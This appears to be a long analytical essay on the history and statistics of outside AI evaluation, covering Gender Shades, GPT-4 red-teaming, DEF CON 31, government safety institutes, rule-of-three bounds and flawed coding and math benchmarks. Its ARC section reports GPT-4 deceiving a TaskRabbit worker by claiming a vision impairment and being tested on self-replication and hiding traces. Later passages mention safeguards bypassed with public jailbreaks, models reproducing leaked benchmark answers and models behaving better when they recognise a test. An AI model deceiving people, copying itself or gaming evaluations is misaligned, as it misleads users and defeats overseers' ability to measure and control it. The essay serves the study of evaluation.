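Outsiders have tested AI systems since the 1980s, contrary to the claim in premise (3) that AI evaluation is immature because outside red-teaming of AI has little precedent. For most of those decades, they tested products with a single job, such as recognising a face, and looked for errors or unfair treatment. They began to test whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon, or copy itself to another computer, only in the 2020s.

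### Speech, faces and court records

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) traces benchmarking to the "Common Task Framework" of the 1980s. The American military's research agency paid several teams to work on speech recognition, and a government laboratory scored their programs on recordings the teams had not heard. The laboratory, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later tested face recognition in much the same way. Companies sent in their software, sometimes as prototypes not yet on sale, and NIST ran it on photographs it kept private.

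Audits of algorithms grew out of studies of discrimination, in which social scientists send landlords or employers pairs of applicants who differ only in race, then compare the replies. An auditor can test a program the same way without knowing how it works inside. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, used court records to check a program that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones.

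### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of an AI product came two years later. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that labelled photographed faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing sets of test photographs and found them poorly suited to the job, because 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in the other had lighter skin. They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin colours and the high share of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type using a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru then split into lighter and darker halves. The table gives the percentage of faces that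 each service labelled wrongly.

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A customer who saw only the first column would not have known that IBM's service was wrong about one darker-skinned woman in three. All three services still did worst on darker-skinned women when only the South African portraits were counted, and all of Microsoft's mistakes on those portraits were on darker-skinned women. The South African portraits were of comparable quality and included people of every skin type, whereas in the full set the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have affected the results.

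The basic method came from NIST, which had reported in 2015 that programs of this kind did worse on women's faces. Buolamwini and Gebru added skin type, looked at sex and skin type together, and named the companies whose programs they tested. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, calls their study seminal and lists several that followed it. One found that five commercial image-tagging systems did worse on people with dark skin.

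Buolamwini and Gebru needed no permission, because anyone could send photographs to these services as a customer. But they could learn little about what caused the services' errors. None of the companies disclosed its training data, reported its accuracy on existing benchmarks, or explained whether "gender" meant biological sex or identity.

The companies saw the results in December 2017, about two months before the public did. By August 2018 all three had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's and Kairos's products, which the first audit had left out, misclassified about 31 and 22.5 per cent, respectively, of the darker-skinned women in the same photographs. This suggests that exposure prompted the improvement but does not prove it, because nobody had measured earlier versions of Amazon's and Kairos's products,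 which might also have been improving.

The test is hard to repeat today. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer supplies the photographs because European privacy law now protects many of them, according to its page *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It has released the original results instead.

### Experts attack language models before release

A face classifier of this kind gives one of two answers, so an auditor can count the wrong ones. A language model can produce almost any text, so a tester first has to find the requests that lead to harm. Developers turned to red-teaming to find them. In 2022 Anthropic paid 324 online workers to try to get harmful replies from its models, and published nearly 39,000 of their attempts. Burden and colleagues treat that study as an archetype of "Evals", their name for the branch of AI evaluation that looks for unsafe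 behaviour.

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to test early versions of GPT-4 by attacking them. The method came from computer security, but using biologists and arms-control experts to attack a product that could discuss their subjects was new.

OpenAI described the experts' findings in GPT-4's system card, the safety document published with the model in March 2023. Burden cites its warnings that the model might help people find genetic sequences for anthrax or vulnerabilities in software, and that with extra tools it might help them make dangerous chemicals. OpenAI trained the model to refuse many such requests, but Burden asks why the company released it at all, knowing these risks. The experts had no vote on the release. OpenAI had picked them itself, and it acknowledged that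 the group leaned towards English-speaking Western countries.

### The Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside non-profit based in California, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself to other computers without human help. A system that could do this might be hard to switch off.

ARC placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing before it acted, and delegate work to copies of itself. It also gave the model a little money and an account for using a language model over the internet. The tasks included tricking a particular person into giving away a password, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces. In one episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When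 the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Many people repeated the story, usually without mentioning that an ARC researcher was operating the web browser on GPT-4's instructions, because ARC had no good browsing tool for the model.

ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), which might have brought out more ability. It also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and had improved on some of the weaknesses that limited the earlier ones. Success by the earlier versions would have given OpenAI clear grounds for alarm, but their failure did not show what the released model could do with more training or better tools.

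ARC also tested Anthropic's Claude, according to METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). The team that ran these tests, then called ARC Evals and later METR, published its first public report in August 2023. The report described a method for testing whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar problems. The agents the team tested completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. The tests were meant to give early warning, so they were useful even though models at the time mostly failed them, provided that somebody kept running them.

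ARC's testing had less earlier work to draw on than any other outside testing of the period. NIST had tested prototypes for mistakes, and security firms had long attacked unreleased software to see whether an intruder could break in, but ARC was looking for harm the product itself might do.

### DEF CON 31

In August 2023, members of the public attacked language models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, at DEF CON 31, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to assert a false sum, which one student did with 9 + 10 = 21.

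The organisers counted 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations, and judges accepted about 15 per cent of the conversations as successful attacks. That figure does not show how often the models failed in normal use, because the participants were all trying to make them fail and could choose the easier challenges. In a later report, the organisers noted that many successful attacks looked like ordinary requests. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a character, or who mentions a false belief in passing, can get a harmful answer without meaning to.

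The format, with its time limits and points, came from hacking contests. The new part was that eight companies agreed to let a large crowd, including many people who had never worked on AI, attack their models at once. A crowd can find odd failures that a small team would miss, but 50 minutes is too short to tell whether a model could help a determined criminal over several weeks.

### Governments test models before release

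Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. By the following February it had two dozen researchers and called itself the world's first state-backed organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published their results at the end of the year.

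The American testers got past Claude's safeguards in most cases with methods that were already public. o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 hacking exercises, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 per cent. Both models are now obsolete, so these figures are not evidence about current systems.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British team worked in its first year. Most of its methods had a history elsewhere:

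- For automated tests, a language model marked the answers using criteria that subject experts had written, and the team checked its marks against those of human experts.
- Many of the hacking tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, a format from hacking contests in which the attacker has to find a hidden string of text in a target computer.
- In "human uplift" studies, some people attempted a task with AI and others with only existing tools such as internet search, as in a drug trial.
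- The team wrote and approved its plans and draft reports before it received a model, as scientists do when they preregister an experiment. This left less to argue about under deadline pressure.

The institute wanted to run these tests in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, and worrying results would trigger expert red-teaming and other manual work that could last several weeks. The institute admitted it did not know how well the quick tests predicted the results of the slower ones. Under this plan, a danger missed by the quick tests would not trigger the slower tests that might have found it.

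The institute's list of needs overlapped with ARC's. Testers should be able to fine-tune the model and use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. They also needed more time before release, technical discussions with the company's own testers, and a guarantee that the company would not record their questions. Governments and companies had yet to agree on which results would be too dangerous, or what a company should do if a model produced them. The institute considered the science "too nascent" to certify that a system was safe.

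Outside testing grew in 2025. By the end of that year, the British institute had tested more than 30 models, and the American institute had tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Anthropic and OpenAI had also run safety tests on each other's released models. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI let it read the model's private reasoning, which ordinary users cannot see. The embedded evaluators that the two companies promised in 2026 would have even closer access.

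### What testers said in October 2024

The workshop that Stanford HAI reported on brought together many of the people doing this work. Its organisers came from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped run the DEF CON event. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had started out as a penetration tester, a job with rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. But when he found a flaw in an AI model, he wrote a paper and posted it online. If other companies had built products on the model, it was unclear whether he should tell them as well as the developer.

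Other people who found flaws in AI systems had the same difficulty. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, says they tended to tell nobody, email a single company, or post on social media before someone else did. People who report conventional security flaws, by contrast, can often rely on legal protection, an established reporting channel and a reward. Google alone had paid them $12 million in the previous year.

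The speakers disagreed about how much AI differs from other software. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence, thought AI was harder to test because its output is partly random and the cause of a harmful answer is difficult to trace. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, which pays hackers to find flaws, thought that looking for flaws in AI was very similar to looking for them in other software. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that established secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

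Testers outside computer security had fewer established practices to copy. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that nobody had a clear way to tell which evaluators were trustworthy, or on which subjects. Deb Raji, who had audited algorithms for years, said that auditors had little protection against retaliation and that the companies they audited faced little accountability.

### Reinventing the wheel

When Apollo Research called for a "science of evals" in January 2024, some researchers thought it was overlooking an existing science. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter for specialists, applauded the initiative but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel".

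Burden argues that "evals" are a small subset of AI evaluation, and warns that large companies will make the two words synonymous. Companies might welcome this, since a red-team exercise is easier to pass than a full assessment of what a system can do and how it affects society. The cognitive sciences have more than a century of methods to offer, but few AI evaluators use them. Psychologists who study infants and animals design experiments to rule out simple explanations before they credit a subject with a sophisticated ability. Psychometricians, who study mental testing, use a statistical method called item response theory to estimate how difficult a question a person can reliably answer.

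The reply is that these traditions did not test for dangerous capabilities in general-purpose systems. Burden and colleagues found that the branch of AI evaluation they call "Evals" developed largely in response to risks from language models. Only 13 of the roughly 125 papers they surveyed belonged to it, compared with 72 on benchmarking. Burden also concedes that the older methods do not transfer easily. Psychologists usually judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, which requires a large and stable population. AI evaluators have only a handful of leading models, which developers keep replacing.

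Burden, however, rejects this reply's assumption that a dangerous capability is a special kind of thing. He argues that writing malware is an ordinary programming skill put to a bad use, so an evaluator could measure the skill with existing methods and then study when a system is likely to misuse it. He is right about the skill, but someone still has to work out how much of it would make a difference to a criminal. The British institute calls this "risk modelling", and exam boards and animal psychologists never had to do it. It means mapping the steps from an ability to an actual attack, often with secret information about who might carry one out.

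The dispute is partly about what counts as an evaluation. In comments to NIST, Apollo Research defined evaluations as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". By that definition, Gender Shades was an evaluation and the field is decades old. Measurement specialists have started to bring older methods into AI evaluation. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats AI evaluation as a measurement problem and draws on a century of psychometrics and educational testing.

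### Which kinds of outside testing had precedents

| Kind of outside test | Earlier precedent | What was new with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rival systems on data that their makers have not seen | Speech recognition in the 1980s | Very little |
| Auditing a product on sale for unequal treatment | Social-science audits, then Gender Shades | Open-ended text, which is harder to mark than a label |
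| Attacking a system to find security flaws | Military "tiger teams" in the 1970s | Attacks in plain language by people who cannot program |
| Government tests of unreleased products | NIST's tests of face recognition | Testing for danger as well as accuracy, with no fixed use in mind |
| Testing how far a model would help someone cause mass harm | None for AI | Nearly everything except the trial design |
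| Testing whether a system could escape its developer's control | None | Everything except some of the hacking tasks |

Premise (3) is therefore true for the last two rows but mostly false for the others. Those two rows matter a great deal to the argument because decisions about releasing the most advanced models depend heavily on them.

Even there, the lack of precedent only partly explains why the practice was immature. ARC in 2023 and the British institute in 2024 both wanted to fine-tune the models, and the institute also wanted more time. A developer can grant such requests quickly if it chooses to. The lack of precedent mattered more in deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much, because no older field had an answer and no company could simply provide one.

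## What a red-team exercise can and cannot show

Testers who get a harmful answer from a model, and can get it again, have proved that the harm is possible. If they don't get one, the model may be safe, or they may have tried the wrong things. That would be true even if governments and companies agreed on how much help with a weapon is too much. CSET points out that people tend to treat red-teaming as a guarantee, and take a promise to red-team a model for safety as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

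A red-team exercise can prove that a model is capable of a behavior by producing one example. Failed attempts can't rule the behavior out, even with better methods, because nobody can try everything a user might type.

A failure also doesn't show how often the model fails in that way, or whether anyone would get hurt. For example, the model might have produced a convincing poison recipe that doesn't work.

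A clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, can be good evidence about how often a model fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, compares two possible rates of harmful answers, 1 per cent and half a per cent of test prompts. A clean run of 520 prompts is about fourteen times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur concludes that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. That is true but easy to misread, because one failure in 520 would also favour the lower rate, by about seven to one, since testers would expect more than one failure at either rate. If the two rates were ten times smaller, a clean run would favour the lower one by only 1.3 to 1.

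### Where each step limits the conclusion

A red-team exercise starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they want to do and what resources they have. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six early exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Some had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but more simply asked testers to find "harmful" behaviour. Developers hoped that a vague request would produce a wide variety of attacks, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Such an exercise can leave harder areas untested, and readers of the results could mistake those areas for safe ones.

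The wording of the instructions also affects how often attacks succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. A language model then followed each of the 45 versions to attack five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they didn't. Including definitions of harm lowered the success rate from 18.7 to 15.1 per cent. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

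These attackers were programs, and people might respond differently. The examples and definitions also came from particular exercises, so other features of those instructions may explain part of the difference. Still, Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't rule out a harm that participants weren't told to look for, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

The choice of testers narrows the search further. The six early exercises used hand-picked experts, members of the public or other language models. Members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a large crowd both plenty of time and open-ended instructions. CSET adds that a company chooses its red team based on its own predictions of the model's effects, so the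 team may include nobody who would recognise a harm the company didn't foresee.

Most testers in the six exercises used the same kind of interface as paying customers, though some experts also got a version of the model without safeguards. CSET suggests including such a version whenever the aim is to test safeguards, so that testers can compare the two. If neither version can do the harmful task, testers have learned nothing about the safeguards.

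Testers also usually attack a model by itself, but people often use it inside a product that connects it to other software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that secure components can be vulnerable in combination, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. A product may therefore be vulnerable even if testers found no flaws in its model, and a flaw they did find may be harmless in the product.

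Red-team testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often compare these rates when they measure different things. This is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. One tester may try each attack once, while another tries it fifty times and counts a success if any attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of working, the first tester will report about 5 per cent and the second about 92 per cent for the same model.

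Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft want testers to define three things before they start: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks represent, and what the attacker knows and can do. The judge may still apply the definition badly, and for many harms people dispute the definition itself. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, 69 dealt only with risks such as hate speech, where people disagree about what is harmful.

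Finally, outsiders depend on what the report includes, and in 2024 there were no common rules for what to include. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from recommending against release, while outside teams often have no power to prevent it. The developers described ways to reduce the harms, but often in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked.

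Later reviews found much the same inconsistency. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reported no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming, and repeated the concern that some of it is done for show. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) said the practice lacked a coherent theoretical foundation, although testers broadly shared the aim of covering every kind of harm a system could cause. By 2026, Feffer and colleagues had reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Time limits, for example, ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

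These reviews rely on published accounts, and companies may do more careful work in private. Red-teaming can still be useful even when it is inconsistent. In each of the six early exercises, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent at *p* = 0.3 per cent and lower at any higher rate. A tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

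Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. When a trial reports no cases, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

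A failure rate of 0.3 per cent can produce many failures in a widely used AI system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends turning test results into operational risk by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses, which gives the expected number of failures. At 0.3 per cent, 10 million uses would mean 30,000 expected failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 1,000 clean tests can't rule out 30,000. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, testers would need about 30 million clean trials.

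The table gives Kaur's figures for the probability, in per cent, that a model with the failure rate on the left passes every test.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4 | 12.2 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 | Under 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

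The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. It would probably expose a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, but it would have about a four-in-five chance of missing one that occurs once in 10,000.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and that they represent the situations people care about. Red-teamers deliberately break the first condition by reading each answer before choosing the next prompt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts in this way has run one trial. A second trial would require a different tester to start again with nothing carried over. By this count, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 95 per cent after one clean campaign, however many prompts it contained, and still about 26 per cent after ten.

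Even a fixed list of prompts usually contains fewer independent trials than its length suggests, because its writers often produce many variants of the same request. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of variants and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a list of 1,000 prompts is equivalent to about 294 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 0.3 per cent to roughly 1 per cent.

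A published result can also be unclear about what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But testers had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and Kaur notes that the report omits how many of those were harmful. That number, rather than the number of prompts, would help to predict harm in use, because a user receives one response at a time.

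The second condition fails because a red team's prompts don't resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. People who try hard to make a model fail should cause more failures than ordinary users do, so 1,000 unsuccessful attacks may be better evidence about ordinary use than 1,000 random requests. But those attacks may provide no evidence about a criminal whose method the testers never considered. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it would in use.

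A clean result is stronger evidence of safety if testers know how often they would have found a real problem. To measure this, Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the red team attacks a model known to have the dangerous ability and someone counts how often the team brings it out. The team also needs to know how often its attacks succeed against acceptable models. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A single clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, a clean result multiplies those odds by only 1.5. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable control models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

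### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Testers can treat flaws the same way. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a model, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about a quarter of all flaws. If its 15 are a quarter of the total, the total is 60:

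*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and *m* is the number both found. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so an estimated 30 remain. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's preprint, reports that software engineers have used this method to estimate how many defects two reviewers missed, and credits the idea to Eick and colleagues.

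The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With four shared flaws the total would be 75, and with six it would be 50. The estimate also depends on four conditions, which *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists in a study of deaths in the Gaza conflict. For red-teaming, these are that the set of flaws stays the same between searches, every flaw is equally easy to find, the teams work independently, and nobody makes a mistake matching the two lists.

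Red teams could easily violate all four conditions. A developer may fix flaws between searches, and two testers may disagree about whether two harmful answers reveal the same flaw. Independence is especially hard to achieve because red-teamers often read the same papers and try the same ideas.

Suppose the model has 100 flaws. If two independent teams found 20 and 15 of them, about three flaws would appear on both lists on average. Similar teams might have five in common, because they look in the same places. The formula would then give a total of 60 and suggest that 30 flaws remain, when the real number is 70. Teams with very different specialities rarely find the same flaws, so the formula gives too high a total.

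Public health researchers have the same difficulty when they count people who are hard to reach. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that the estimate is too low if people reached once are more likely to be reached again. The usual remedy is another source of data. Researchers can't tell from two lists alone whether the lists are independent, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three. A developer could likewise hire a third red team, preferably one with a different background.

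A third team would not help with flaws that none of the teams could find, and there may be no fixed total to estimate. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of undiscovered flaws in modern software is essentially unlimited. The argument rests on results in computing theory showing that no general procedure can determine in advance how every program will behave. Spring recommends repairing flaws quickly and building systems that can withstand them, while continuing to remove those that good engineering can prevent. If the same holds for AI models, an estimate such as "30 flaws remain" may be useful for comparing two exercises but not as a literal count.

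Testers can instead estimate how likely the next use is to produce a new kind of failure. One method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 1,000 sessions with a coding assistant produced eight kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 0.8 per cent. This chance can be small even if the list of possible failures is endless, as long as most are very rare.

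*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. A developer who calculates an ordinary confidence bound after every session, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, may stop because of a lucky run. The paper's bound remains valid under repeated checking, so the developer can pick a tolerable chance of a new failure and stop once the bound falls below it. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than simpler versions of Good's estimate.

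Li and colleagues also let the developer decide what counts as a new failure, for example one that existing fixes would not prevent. But the test sessions must reflect the mix of tasks the system will meet in use, or differ from it in a known way. A developer can approximate that mix for ordinary customers by replaying past requests, but has no such record of attacks that nobody has made yet. The bound also leaves out severity, so a rare new failure could be anything from a spelling mistake to a deleted database.

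### Whether a release decision needs an upper bound

A January 2024 post by Apollo Research started an argument about whether evaluators need bounds like these. Apollo wrote that evaluations often aim to estimate the most a model could do. One critic replied that this requires showing that no setup makes the model do something dangerous, which is very hard. Showing one setup that does is much easier. The critic thought that such a demonstration could move governments to act, and that testers should therefore get good at finding dangerous behaviour quickly.

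The critic added that few existing safety standards claim that no failure exists. An aeroplane, for example, only has to be safe within its known operating limits. Another commenter said that an airline wants to know that a plane can safely fly a certain distance and doesn't need to find the distance it could never exceed.

Apollo agreed that demonstrations matter but gave two reasons for wanting bounds as well. First, people will read "we ran all the evaluations and found nothing" as evidence of safety, whatever caveats the testers attach, and more so when a release depends on passing. Second, Apollo said that aviation uses upper bounds. An engineer might say that within a given temperature range, a wing material will break on average once in 10 million flight miles. This bounds the expected failure rate without claiming that the material will never break. Apollo said it didn't know whether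 AI evaluators could produce such guarantees, but thought they should try.

The critic was right that nobody should demand proof that no failure exists. But a company that releases a model accepts some risk, and it can't judge whether that risk is tolerable without estimating how high it might be, even if testing finds dangers quickly. If a skilled team searches for a month and finds nothing, the result is reassuring only if we know how often such a team finds a danger that is there. A positive control measures that detection rate, which provides a kind of upper bound on the risk.

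Another suggestion in the same discussion was to report how much effort a model had withstood. Testers would attack it with the most efficient method available and report how much computing power they had used without success. The person who proposed this conceded that the figure would guarantee nothing, since someone might invent a better method the next day. But a company could at least use it to compare two models and to get some idea of which attackers had the resources to succeed.

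The evidence a company needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator needs evidence that favours safety by a hundred to one. To distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, 915 independent trials without harm are enough. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same test takes about 92,000 trials.

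Passive testing is impractical for the rarest harms. If a harm occurs less than about once in 70,000 trials, even 100,000 clean trials don't reach odds of two to one. Nobody knows whether help with biological weapons is that rare in any given model, and targeted attacks could make it much more common. If it is that rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

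This weakens premise (2) of the pessimistic argument, that measurement earns trust only when the practice behind it is mature. Even a mature practice could not prove that a model has no dangerous behaviours, and a half-mature one can already support narrower claims, such as a bound on how often a customer-service model gives harmful answers. Developers can also narrow the claim they need to support by limiting what a model can do. CSET suggests that some exercises could start from a short list of permitted actions instead of a long list of forbidden ones, and the red team would then try to get the model to do anything not on the permitted list.

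## How well the measuring instruments work so far

A bound calculated from 1,000 clean trials is valid only if each trial was marked correctly. In 2026, audits of three well-known AI benchmarks found faults in at least 16 per cent of the tasks in one, about 30 per cent in another and 42 per cent in the third. Results can also be unreliable because some models have become too capable for the tests, some cheat, and some recognise that they are being tested.

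### Wrong answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests from the project check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 because many problems in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Three experts independently checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

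By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9 per cent and was rising slowly, so OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some hidden tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for work beyond the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests checked three because the original programmers had fixed three at once.

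That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, only three points above the record at the time. The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so it would have missed most tests that accepted wrong fixes.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the description word for word for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its private reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the description omitted. Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise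 it, so nobody can tell from the total score how much each has affected it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. But SWE-bench Pro had the same kinds of fault. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of those tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

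The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A model with the higher score passed 587 tasks. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but the agents' review found only about 30 tasks where leniency was the main problem. In other cases, the models may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

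Mathematics should be easier to mark than software. FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems written and vetted by mathematicians, nearly all of them kept private. Epoch AI estimated at release that 7 per cent of the problems had errors. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) used a cautious figure of 10 per cent, and judged that another 20 per cent of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose to 42 per cent after people checked the flags. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, of the original 350. Some of the problems may have seemed too hard only because the answer key was wrong.

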